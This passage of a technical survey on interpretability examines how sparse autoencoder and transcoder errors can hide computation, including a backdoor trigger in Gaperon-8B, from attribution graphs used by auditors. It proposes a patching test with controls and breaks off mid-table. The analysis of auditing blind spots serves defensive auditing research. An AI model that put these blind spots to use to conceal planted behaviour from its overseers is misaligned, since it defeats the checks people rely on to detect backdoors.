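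Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from the original activation $x$ towards another activation $x_1$ means adding a multiple of $x_1 - x$. This subtracts part of $x$, and the subtraction is itself disruptive. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which doesn't include $x$. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report that this problem might explain much of the difference between real and random directions.

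Against this baseline, Lee and Heimersheim no longer found SAE errors pathological. SAE errors and the baseline changes had nearly the same effect at layer 6, but how closely they matched varied considerably between layers.

This removes one argument for missing features but doesn't show that the errors are noise. If activations are sums of features, then $x_1 - x_2$ is also a combination of real features, so an error made of missing features could well have a similar effect. But Lee and Heimersheim got nearly the same result when they drew $x_1$ and $x_2$ at random from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, so noise with those statistics is enough to do about this much harm.

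The idea that reconstructions are unnatural has some independent support. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes activations built from SAE features to statistically resemble real ones. These synthetic activations lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If reconstructions lack plateaus too, later layers may respond strongly to small reconstruction errors.

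These comparisons use averages over many tokens, so they could miss a few directions with a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that split each concept's vector into a small part, built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The small part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, that other concept entered the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment shows that a component with little variance can have most of the effect, but it did not test whether an SAE would lose that component.

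Conversely, Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, rather than the activation, usually have large errors but change the output little. Much of what those SAEs discard evidently has little effect on the next token.

### Removing errors from a circuit

A more direct test of whether the model uses the error is to remove it while the model performs a particular task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained or downloaded SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer, and treated both features and errors as nodes of a circuit.

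To find the important nodes, they estimated what would happen if they patched each one. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node $a$ is

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\big),$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the singular prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the node's value on the plural one. A large positive effect means that the node helps to tell the model the subject is plural.

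They kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit $C$, replaced all others with their average values over the dataset, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as $M$, and 0 means it does no better than $\varnothing$.

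Removing the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupted both models and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs did less damage. One likely reason is that a residual stream error can contain part of any earlier layer's output, while an MLP or attention error contains part of only one layer's output.

This difference is mildly encouraging for circuit tracing with CLTs, whose error nodes also belong to MLP outputs. But the experiment used SAEs, so the difference may not hold for transcoders.

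When Marks and colleagues kept every error but removed just a few of the circuit's features, the models could no longer do the task. The task evidently requires both the errors and the features. The circuits they labelled by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### A closer look at one grammatical task

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) examined one of these circuits in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a project from AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They used Gemma 2 2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their prompts had a relative clause between the subject and the verb. For example, after "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should continue with "go", not "goes".

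They first found that on some prompts the model had no clear preference between the verb forms. This put the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero and produced extreme scores that distorted the average. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct form. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, a split that the average doesn't show.

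Next they replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Averaging the errors in short runs of layers had little effect, but doing so in layers 11 to 18 alone reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the model needed these errors to compute a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. To test this, they averaged the errors as before but set selected features back to their original values. Restoring that one feature was not enough, but restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Most of the errors' contribution therefore seems to reach the output through features that an SAE represents, although some may reach it in another way.

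The noise explanation could also account for the restoration experiment. If averaging the errors produces unnatural activations, later MLPs may fail to compute their usual features. Restoring those features would then repair the damage even if the errors contained no information about the verb. A commenter on the post raised this objection and suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might just be keeping the activations realistic.

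Kutsyk replied that patching gives a different kind of evidence. Copying an error from a prompt with a plural subject into one with a singular subject raised the score of the plural verb. Noise unrelated to the prompt would not push the model towards one particular answer. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, although both explanations could be partly true.

The patching result shows that the errors contain information about the subject, but the SAE's features may contain the same information. Suppose the model represents a plural subject with a strength of 10, and an SAE feature recovers only 9 of it. The missing 1 is in the error, so copying the error into a singular prompt favours the plural verb, even though the SAE has a good feature for plural subjects. A backdoor trigger split this way would be a small problem for an auditor, because the feature would still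 be visible. The dangerous case is an error that contains a signal no feature represents, and patching the error alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Information can also be present in the error without the model using it. Hua trained linear classifiers on the errors for sentences such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", to detect who was speaking or whether the statement was true. These classifiers at first did better than ones trained on the full activations, but they did worse when a better training method was used, so the first result was probably an artefact. When Hua tried to change the model's answers by adding the directions the classifiers had learned, the direction from the error had less effect than others.

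### Features that form over several layers

Verb agreement is very common in English, so it is odd that these SAEs would miss anything important about it. Rarity can't explain why error nodes matter in one layer after another. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues drew, the error nodes were also strongly connected to one another. Kutsyk and colleagues thought this suggested that the nodes contained successive stages of the same computation.

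Their hypothesis is cross-layer superposition, an idea they took from Anthropic's interpretability researchers. A model may build a feature over several layers, each adding part of it to the residual stream. An SAE at an early layer receives only an unfinished version, which might not correspond to any recognizable concept, and leaves it in the error. An SAE at a later layer can learn the finished feature. This would explain why restoring features at layers 18 and 19 made up for most of the missing errors in earlier layers.

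Kutsyk and colleagues present this as speculation, and not all of them fully agreed. The errors could instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or older versions of a mechanism that training later replaced. The researchers tried to test the idea with crosscoders, which can learn one feature across several layers, but many of the crosscoders' features never activated and they trained too poorly to give an answer.

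Shi and colleagues add that spreading a feature over several layers does not by itself force an SAE to make an error. An unfinished feature is still a direction in the residual stream, and an SAE at that layer could learn it. But if it is shorter than the finished feature, the SAE gains less from learning it, as with any small signal.

The same could happen with a multi-token trigger, such as the French one in Gaperon-8B, whose signal forms over layers 3 to 7. An SAE at a later layer might have a feature for the complete trigger, while SAEs at the layers where the model recognizes it leave the partial signal in their errors.

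## What do error nodes conceal in an attribution graph?

In circuit tracing, where the errors come from transcoders instead of SAEs, an auditor can see which features and outputs an error node affects, but not what produced the error. If a trigger's signal passes through an error node, the auditor can trace the planted behaviour back to that node but no further, because the node has no incoming edges.

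### How researchers compute a graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Each token position has its own error node in every layer, so the graph for a 30-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 1,080 error nodes.

An edge gives the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. Ameisen and colleagues define its weight as

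$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input would rise if the source became one unit stronger. For a CLT feature at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature at layer $\ell_t$, this linear weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

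Here $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction that the target responds to. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry the vector to the target. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

An error node has no decoder, so its edge weight is computed with the error vector in the decoder's place, as $\varepsilon^{\top} J\,W_{\text{enc},t}$. A large positive weight means that the error contains something that excites the target. An auditor could use this weight to discover, for example, that an error node is feeding a feature for French text.

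The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, so they account for everything that activated it on this prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". Something earlier in the prompt caused the error, because the real MLP computed its whole output from the residual stream, including the part that the CLT missed. But the MLP is nonlinear and no feature represents the missing part, so the local replacement model stores the error as a constant, which has no inputs to trace.

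### Influence and the two scores

Most of the effects in a graph are indirect, so researchers need a measure that counts paths of every length. Zhuo and colleagues set out the one that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the target's total, so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. With $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ for the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$, the influence matrix is

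$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers paths of one edge, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on.

We can picture this as a random walk backwards through the graph. The walk starts at the output and repeatedly moves to one of the current node's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node, which has no inputs. The influence of a token or error node on the output is the probability that the walk ends there.

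The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens $E$ on the output $t$, which is the probability that the walk gets all the way back to the prompt:

$$R = \sum_{e\in E} B_{t,e}.$$

The completeness score gives partial credit. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from errors. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where $v$ runs over the features and the output, and the output itself has a weight of one. Over many walks, this is the fraction of steps that don't land on an error node.

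In a small example graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. Out of 100 walks starting at the output, 40 end at the output's error node and 60 go to the feature. From there, 30 reach the token and 30 end at the feature's error node, so the replacement score is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The walks take 160 steps in total, and 70 of these land on error nodes, so the completeness score is $90/160$, or about 0.56.

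The two scores are related by

$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{L},$$

where $L$ is the average number of steps in a walk (1.6 in the example). If two graphs trace the same share of influence back to tokens, the one with longer paths has the higher completeness score. The replacement score is more relevant to an auditor who wants to trace a behaviour back to a trigger, because one error node anywhere on a path is enough to cut it off.

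Influence tracks real effects to some extent. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, but they did not test error nodes this way.

An error node can decide an answer even when it supplies a small share of the input. Suppose features add 9 to the logit of a French word and 9.5 to the logit of an English word, and an error adds 1 to the French word alone. The French word wins by 10 to 9.5, but without the error the model would have answered in English. The error supplies only a tenth of the input to the French word's logit, so the replacement score is 0.9 if the features trace back entirely to tokens.

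The error is easier to notice if the auditor traces the difference between the two logits, which Hanna and colleagues' library supports. The features then contribute −0.5 and the error contributes 1, so the error's share by magnitude is two thirds. However, the auditor has to know which two answers to compare.

### Published scores

Error nodes usually account for a smaller share of influence in CLTs than in per-layer transcoders. The rows below come from different models and prompts, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable.

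| Source | Model and dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT (one example prompt) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders (same prompt) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, best CLT (100 prompts) | 0.617 | 0.902 |
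| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU CLT (same prompts) | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The first two rows have nearly equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. By the formula above, the average walk has about two steps in the CLT graph and almost three in the per-layer graph, so a path through the per-layer graph has more chances to reach an error node. Per-layer transcoders also often need a chain of near-duplicate features, which a single missing feature can break.

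These scores are a more lenient test than running the full replacement model. Every feature in a graph keeps the activation it had in the original model, so errors can't compound. The full replacement model built from the CLT in the first row matched the original model's next token only half the time.

Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a higher replacement score. The JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained left 32% of the variance unexplained, more than any of their other CLTs, yet it had the second-highest replacement score of the four. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token instead of 360), which give influence more paths that avoid errors. *CLT-Forge* reports that training a CLT to maximize the replacement score directly gave noisy and unstable results.

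*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives another reason not to treat the amount of error as a measure of what a graph misses. The researchers kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A graph built from every neuron would have no error nodes, and so a replacement score of 1, but it would be very hard to read.

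The same researchers found that transcoders, like SAEs, can differ widely between training runs. In a transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in another run, and these made up 14% of all feature activations. The random seed could therefore affect what a graph leaves in the error, although the experiments used per-layer transcoders, and CLTs may be more consistent.

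### An average leaves out the trigger

These scores come from ordinary text, so they provide no evidence about a triggered prompt. Two CLTs could behave identically on all text without the trigger but differ when it is present. On a triggered prompt, a CLT with features for the trigger's signal might have a replacement score of 0.62, while one that leaves the whole signal in the error would score 0. Both would have the same average score on any sample of ordinary prompts, because the features that distinguish them never activate there.

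Even if a triggered prompt got into the sample by accident, it would hardly change the average. If 100 ordinary prompts score 0.62 and one triggered prompt scores 0, the average is about 0.614.

The usual way of choosing prompts makes it even less likely that one will contain a trigger by chance. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model correctly predicted the next word of the original text, and Ameisen and colleagues also required a correct prediction. An English document that happened to contain Gaperon's French trigger would normally continue in English, but the backdoored model would predict French, so the filter would discard the prompt. An auditor who wants to know how much of a triggered response the features explain has to compute the scores on the triggered prompt itself.

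### What pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep just enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

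To measure the cost, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph is far easier to read than the largest one, but it leaves almost a third of the weighted input unexplained. Pruning can also remove error nodes. If a trigger's signal is split across dozens of layers and positions, each error node may have too little influence to be kept, even if the nodes together determine the output.

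On long prompts, the graph omits some features entirely. Hanna and Ameisen traced the inputs of at most 7,500 features per prompt, chosen by influence. The diagrams in published case studies are smaller still, because researchers select the nodes they find most informative and group similar ones together. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are dull but necessary.

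### A refusal with no visible cause

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled the letters and capitals of the request, producing strings such as "EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". The model still refused. The graph showed refusal features at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal could not be traced back to whatever in the request had caused it.

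Their largest CLT for this model had an average normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. They suggest it did worse on this prompt because it was so unlike ordinary text. A trigger made of random characters could have the same effect, so an auditor would see readable features for the planted behaviour but not for its cause. If the trigger were made of common words, it might activate many familiar features instead, and the graph could look more complete without showing what was special about that combination of words.

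Error nodes can also hide the important step on a normal prompt. When Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, its "correct answer" features were active on the option 1945. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how the model computed these features. They found contributions from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other words, and they could not trace the mechanism any further.

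### Why the model attended to a word

Even a graph with no error can omit a trigger, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. Suppose an attention head at the last position reads from two words. Word A adds 1 to the score for a French answer and word B subtracts 1. Normally the head gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, so the score is −0.8 and the model answers in English. The trigger reverses the weights, which raises the score to 0.8, so the model answers in French.

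In the graph for the triggered prompt, A contributes 0.9 and B contributes −0.1. Both are tokens, so the replacement score is 1. But the trigger has no edge to the output, because it only changed the weights, which are held fixed in the graph.

Something similar happens in real models. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The clear difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group when it didn't.

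They discovered this by extending the graphs to cover attention. Before normalization, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the position that is looking, $q$, and the residual stream at the position it looks at, $k$. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs to write both as sums of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \Big(\sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k\Big).$$

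Multiplying out the attention score gives one term for each pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that contributed most. For the banana question, the important pairs combined a colour with "banana". When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to the attention heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The researchers also record how much each head contributes to each edge, which connects the explanation of the attention pattern to the rest of the graph.

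This fills much of the gap, but it reintroduces the errors. The terms $\varepsilon_q$ and $\varepsilon_k$ interact with the features and with each other, so if the SAEs miss a trigger's signal, it would affect attention through unlabeled terms. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives to residual-stream SAEs, but these accumulated so much error over the layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. With the SAEs, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, because that depends on how all the words' scores compare.

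Open-source tools have been slower to include attention. *CLT-Forge* still froze attention patterns in 2026, and its developers list attention as an important next step. Freezing the patterns might not completely hide Gaperon's French trigger. The heads that assemble the signal copy information from the trigger's tokens, and a graph records copied information, but it would not explain why those heads attended to the trigger.

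Graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, which matters for backdoors that work by switching features off. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and a trigger could suppress refusal features in the same way. A standard graph for the triggered prompt would then omit those refusal features. Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed features by comparing a prompt that had a known name with one that had an invented name. An auditor who has a triggered prompt can make the same kind of comparison by removing the trigger.

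### Shallow explanations of deep circuits

CLTs can also reproduce a model's MLP outputs perfectly while giving the wrong account of how it computed them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network whose workings the researchers knew because they had set the weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first MLP computes

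$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of the first two values is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two values do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so its output is positive only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

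The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, four first-layer features recognized the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the second MLP's output directly. A graph built from this CLT would have no error and show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but the real network can't compute the answer without the second MLP's neuron. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned both steps.

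The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because using an active feature to write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating everything a feature writes. If a feature writes equally long vectors to 16 layers, the concatenated vector is only four times as long as one of them, whereas the vectors of 16 separate features would have a total length 16 times as long. If a CLT only limits the number of active features, writing to extra layers isn't penalized at all.

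Ameisen and colleagues noticed a milder case in their own graphs. To complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark", their 18-layer model seemed to use features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened one another over several layers. Per-layer transcoders showed this as a path with seven Copenhagen features, but the CLT merged them into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the model really does use the longer process.

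Critics of the toy experiment question whether it matters that the CLT shows a one-step circuit where the network uses two steps, since both give the same outputs on all 16 inputs. One critic suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, where a memorized table might well give different answers from the network. The researchers agreed that this would be informative, but argued that a circuit can be wrong about the model's method even if it always predicts the right output. The experiment is also limited because the toy network has so few inputs that memorizing them is easy, while memorizing every relevant combination of words in a language model could take far too many features.

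The evidence from language models is mixed. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that the first layer of a CLT had over three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also used both kinds of dictionary to explain how Gemma 2 2B can recite the MIT software licence. The CLT graph looked like pure memorization from early features. The per-layer graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing that feature altered the model's predictions in an invented licence as well. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, so the CLT may have missed one feature, or the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that the model doesn't use.

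The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base don't have the same concentration of active features in the early layers. Both the best one and the JumpReLU version had the most active features at layer 16 of 36. Early layers did have more active features than their small errors would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues consider consistent with the shortcut argument. The later peak may mean that the problem is less severe in larger models, but the number of active features in each layer is only indirect evidence of which steps the CLT skips.

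A shortcut wouldn't necessarily hide a backdoor. If an early feature responds to the trigger and writes the planted output directly, the graph shows a more direct connection between the two than the model has. But an auditor could draw the wrong conclusions about the steps in between. For example, the model might first recognize Latin religious phrases in general and then switch language, while the CLT shows a feature for one exact phrase. The auditor would then expect only that phrase to trigger the backdoor, and might not test the variants that also trigger it.

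## How can one test whether a trigger runs through the error?

If we already know the trigger, as researchers do when they or their colleagues planted the backdoor, we can run the model on a prompt with the trigger and on a similar prompt without it. We then swap the reconstruction errors between the two runs and see whether the planted behaviour moves with them.

### Patching

This exchange is a form of patching, as were the experiments that traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If a researcher copies an MLP output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and the score for "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", that output carried information about the landmark.

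Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about places, so the experiment can't show where the model represents English. To study a trigger, we need a control prompt that is as similar as possible to the triggering prompt but doesn't set off the backdoor.

Kulumba and colleagues made such controls by putting the nine tokens of Gaperon's French trigger in random order. Reordering its three words was not enough, because four of the five other word orders still produced French at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens lowered the median logit difference between French and English words from 5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger. About 12% of the scrambled prompts still favoured French, so a researcher should check each control before using it.

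The choice of control can change the result considerably. To trace the trigger's signal, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, but the model then produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases. Restoring the triggered activation at the last position in layer 3 recovered only 1% of the trigger's effect when the other trigger positions held noise, but 47% when they held common English words. The noise had damaged the other positions so badly that later attention heads could not finish assembling the signal.

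Patching can also go in either direction. Copying an activation from the triggered run into the control run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the control activation into the triggered run tests whether the behaviour needs the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two results can disagree. If the behaviour requires both activations A and B, adding only one to the control run doesn't produce it, but removing either one from the triggered run stops it. If A or B alone is enough, adding either one produces the behaviour, but removing only one doesn't stop it.

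### Four runs at one site

Take an SAE on the residual stream at one layer, and consider the last token of the trigger. We run the model on the triggered prompt $T$ and the control prompt $C$, and split each activation into its reconstruction and its error:

$$x_T = \hat{x}_T + \varepsilon_T, \qquad x_C = \hat{x}_C + \varepsilon_C.$$

We then run the model on the control prompt four times. Each time, we overwrite the activation at that site with a reconstruction from one of the prompts plus an error from one of the prompts, and let the rest of the network run normally. Let $m_{fe}$ be the French-English logit difference when the features come from prompt $f$ and the error comes from prompt $e$. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

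| Features from | Error from | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Control | $m_{CC} = -4$ |
| Trigger | Control | $m_{TC} = -1$ |
| Control | Trigger | $m_{CT} = 3$ |
| Trigger | Trigger | $m_{TT} = 8$ |

The trigger's total effect at this site is $m_{TT} - m_{CC} = 12$. We can divide it into three parts:

$$\text{feature share} = \frac{m_{TC}-m_{CC}}{m_{TT}-m_{CC}} = \frac{3}{12} = 25\%,$$

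$$\text{error share} = \frac{m_{CT}-m_{CC}}{m_{TT}-m_{CC}} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 58\%,$$

$$\text{interaction} = \frac{m_{TT}-m_{TC}-m_{CT}+m_{CC}}{m_{TT}-m_{CC}} = \frac{2}{12} \approx 17\%.$$

The feature share, the error share and the interaction always add up to 100%. The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when the triggered features and the triggered error are present together. If the backdoor needed both, the feature and error shares would be zero and the interaction 100%. If either alone were enough, both shares would be 100% and the interaction −100%.

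We can also use the same four numbers to measure the effect of removing each part from the triggered activation. In this example, removing the triggered error would lower the logit difference from 8 to −1, a drop equal to 75% of the total effect, and the model would return to English. Removing the triggered features would lower it from 8 to 3, or 42% of the total effect, and the model would still favour French. These percentages exceed the error and feature shares by the size of the interaction.

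A yes-or-no measure, such as which language the model preferred, would lose much of this detail. The triggered features would appear to have no effect, because −1 still means English. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference for patching partly because it gives finer control and can detect components that work against an answer.

The four runs also show whether the features contain the same signal as the error, which patching the error alone did not show in the verb-agreement experiments. If a trigger feature recovers 90% of the signal, and the effect is proportional to the signal, the feature accounts for 90% of the effect and the error for 10%.

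The run with both parts from the triggered prompt should match the original model's output on that prompt. If the match is poor, some of the trigger's signal is reaching the output from other token positions. In Gaperon-8B, the French signal forms in layers 3 to 7, so a test in or before those layers should patch all nine trigger positions.

This design combines four standard patching runs, but apparently no published study has used all of them on a backdoored model. Marks and colleagues patched error nodes individually in their verb-agreement circuits. An experiment described below combined new features with an old error, as in the second row of the table.

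### Ruling out general damage

Splicing is simpler because it needs only one prompt, but it gives weaker evidence because it deletes the error instead of replacing it with one from a similar prompt. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends keeping the error when editing features, so that damage from removing it doesn't distort the result.

Splicing an SAE into a model can stop a backdoor from working even if the SAE's dictionary has a good trigger feature. Antoun and colleagues trained an SAE in which one feature identified the French trigger perfectly, yet splicing it in stopped the model from switching to French. When they tested whether removing features would suppress the backdoor, they counted only SAEs whose splice left the switch working at least half the time. This rule makes sense for studying features, but it excludes the SAEs whose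 errors may matter most to the backdoor.

Swapping errors is less disruptive than deleting them, because the model still receives an error of roughly normal size. But the mixed activations never occur in normal use, so the four-run test also needs controls.

One control replaces the trigger's error with an equally large change in a random direction. In the error-only run, instead of adding $\varepsilon_T - \varepsilon_C$ to the control activation, we can add a random vector of the same length and check that the model doesn't start to favour French. We should also subtract such a vector from the triggered activation. If this lowers the logit difference from 8 to 0, most of the fall from 8 to −1 in the example could be general damage, and we couldn't conclude that the backdoor needed anything specific in the error. Models tolerate purely random changes unusually well, as the dispute over "pathological"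 SAE errors showed, so a fairer comparison uses the difference between the errors on two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length.

A second check is to patch in errors from other rare strings, such as Latin phrases or random characters, that were not trained as triggers. An SAE may reconstruct any unfamiliar text badly, and a large, strange error might disturb the model's choice of language even if it contains no trigger signal. Gaperon allows an especially good comparison because it has both a French and a German trigger. If each trigger's error raises the scores of words in its own language, general disruption is a poor explanation for both effects.

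Finally, the model should still be able to write French under the same conditions when openly asked. Antoun and colleagues used ordinary translation requests to distinguish trigger features from French features, but they didn't test these requests with the SAEs spliced in. If a splice also prevents the model from following such requests, it has damaged the model's ability to write French, and we can learn little about the trigger from the backdoor's failure. The requests should produce about as strong a preference for French as the trigger does, because a stronger request might survive damage that would stop the trigger.

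### When features and error cancel each other

Even with these controls, the shares can be misleading, because any mistake in the reconstruction leaves the opposite mistake in the error.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how large this problem can be in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The experiments mostly used TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores. In the five public pairs of TopK SAEs that Li tested, $k$ was 16 or 32, out of 32,768 features. Li set one active feature to zero and checked which features the SAE at the next layer kept. The selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases.

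Such changes are common because many features score just below the cutoff. A tiny increase can lift one of them past it, and its activation jumps from zero to about the value of the cutoff, while another feature drops to zero. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it altered the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation being reconstructed had changed. The error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess.

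An extreme example shows how this could affect the four-run test. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each entry of a two-entry vector and keeps only the feature with the larger activation. The control activation is $(5.1, 5)$, so the SAE keeps the first feature, reconstructs $(5.1, 0)$ and leaves an error of $(0, 5)$. The trigger raises the second entry by 0.2, giving $(5.1, 5.2)$. Now the SAE keeps the second feature, reconstructs $(0, 5.2)$ and leaves an error of $(5.1, 0)$.

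The activation has hardly changed, but the reconstruction and the error are completely different. If we combine the triggered features with the control error, we get $(0, 10.2)$, where the second entry has risen by 5.2 instead of the actual 0.2. If we combine the control features with the triggered error, we get $(10.2, 0)$, where the second entry has fallen by 5. If the output depends linearly on the second entry, the feature share is 2,600% and the error share is −2,500%.

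Very large shares with opposite signs are a clear warning, but milder cancellation could go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the features had a share of 25% and the error 58%, but the real split might be 45% and 38%, with the SAE's mistakes moving 20 percentage points from the features to the error.

Li also tested how this affects a model's output, using prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which a singular verb should follow. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, Li removed or weakened one feature at a time and recorded how the logit difference between the two verb forms changed. Li then tried to reproduce the change by patching the next layer's features into the model while keeping the error from before the intervention. The results, averaged over 4,893 interventions, were:

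| Features patched in, with the old error | Average miss in the logit difference |
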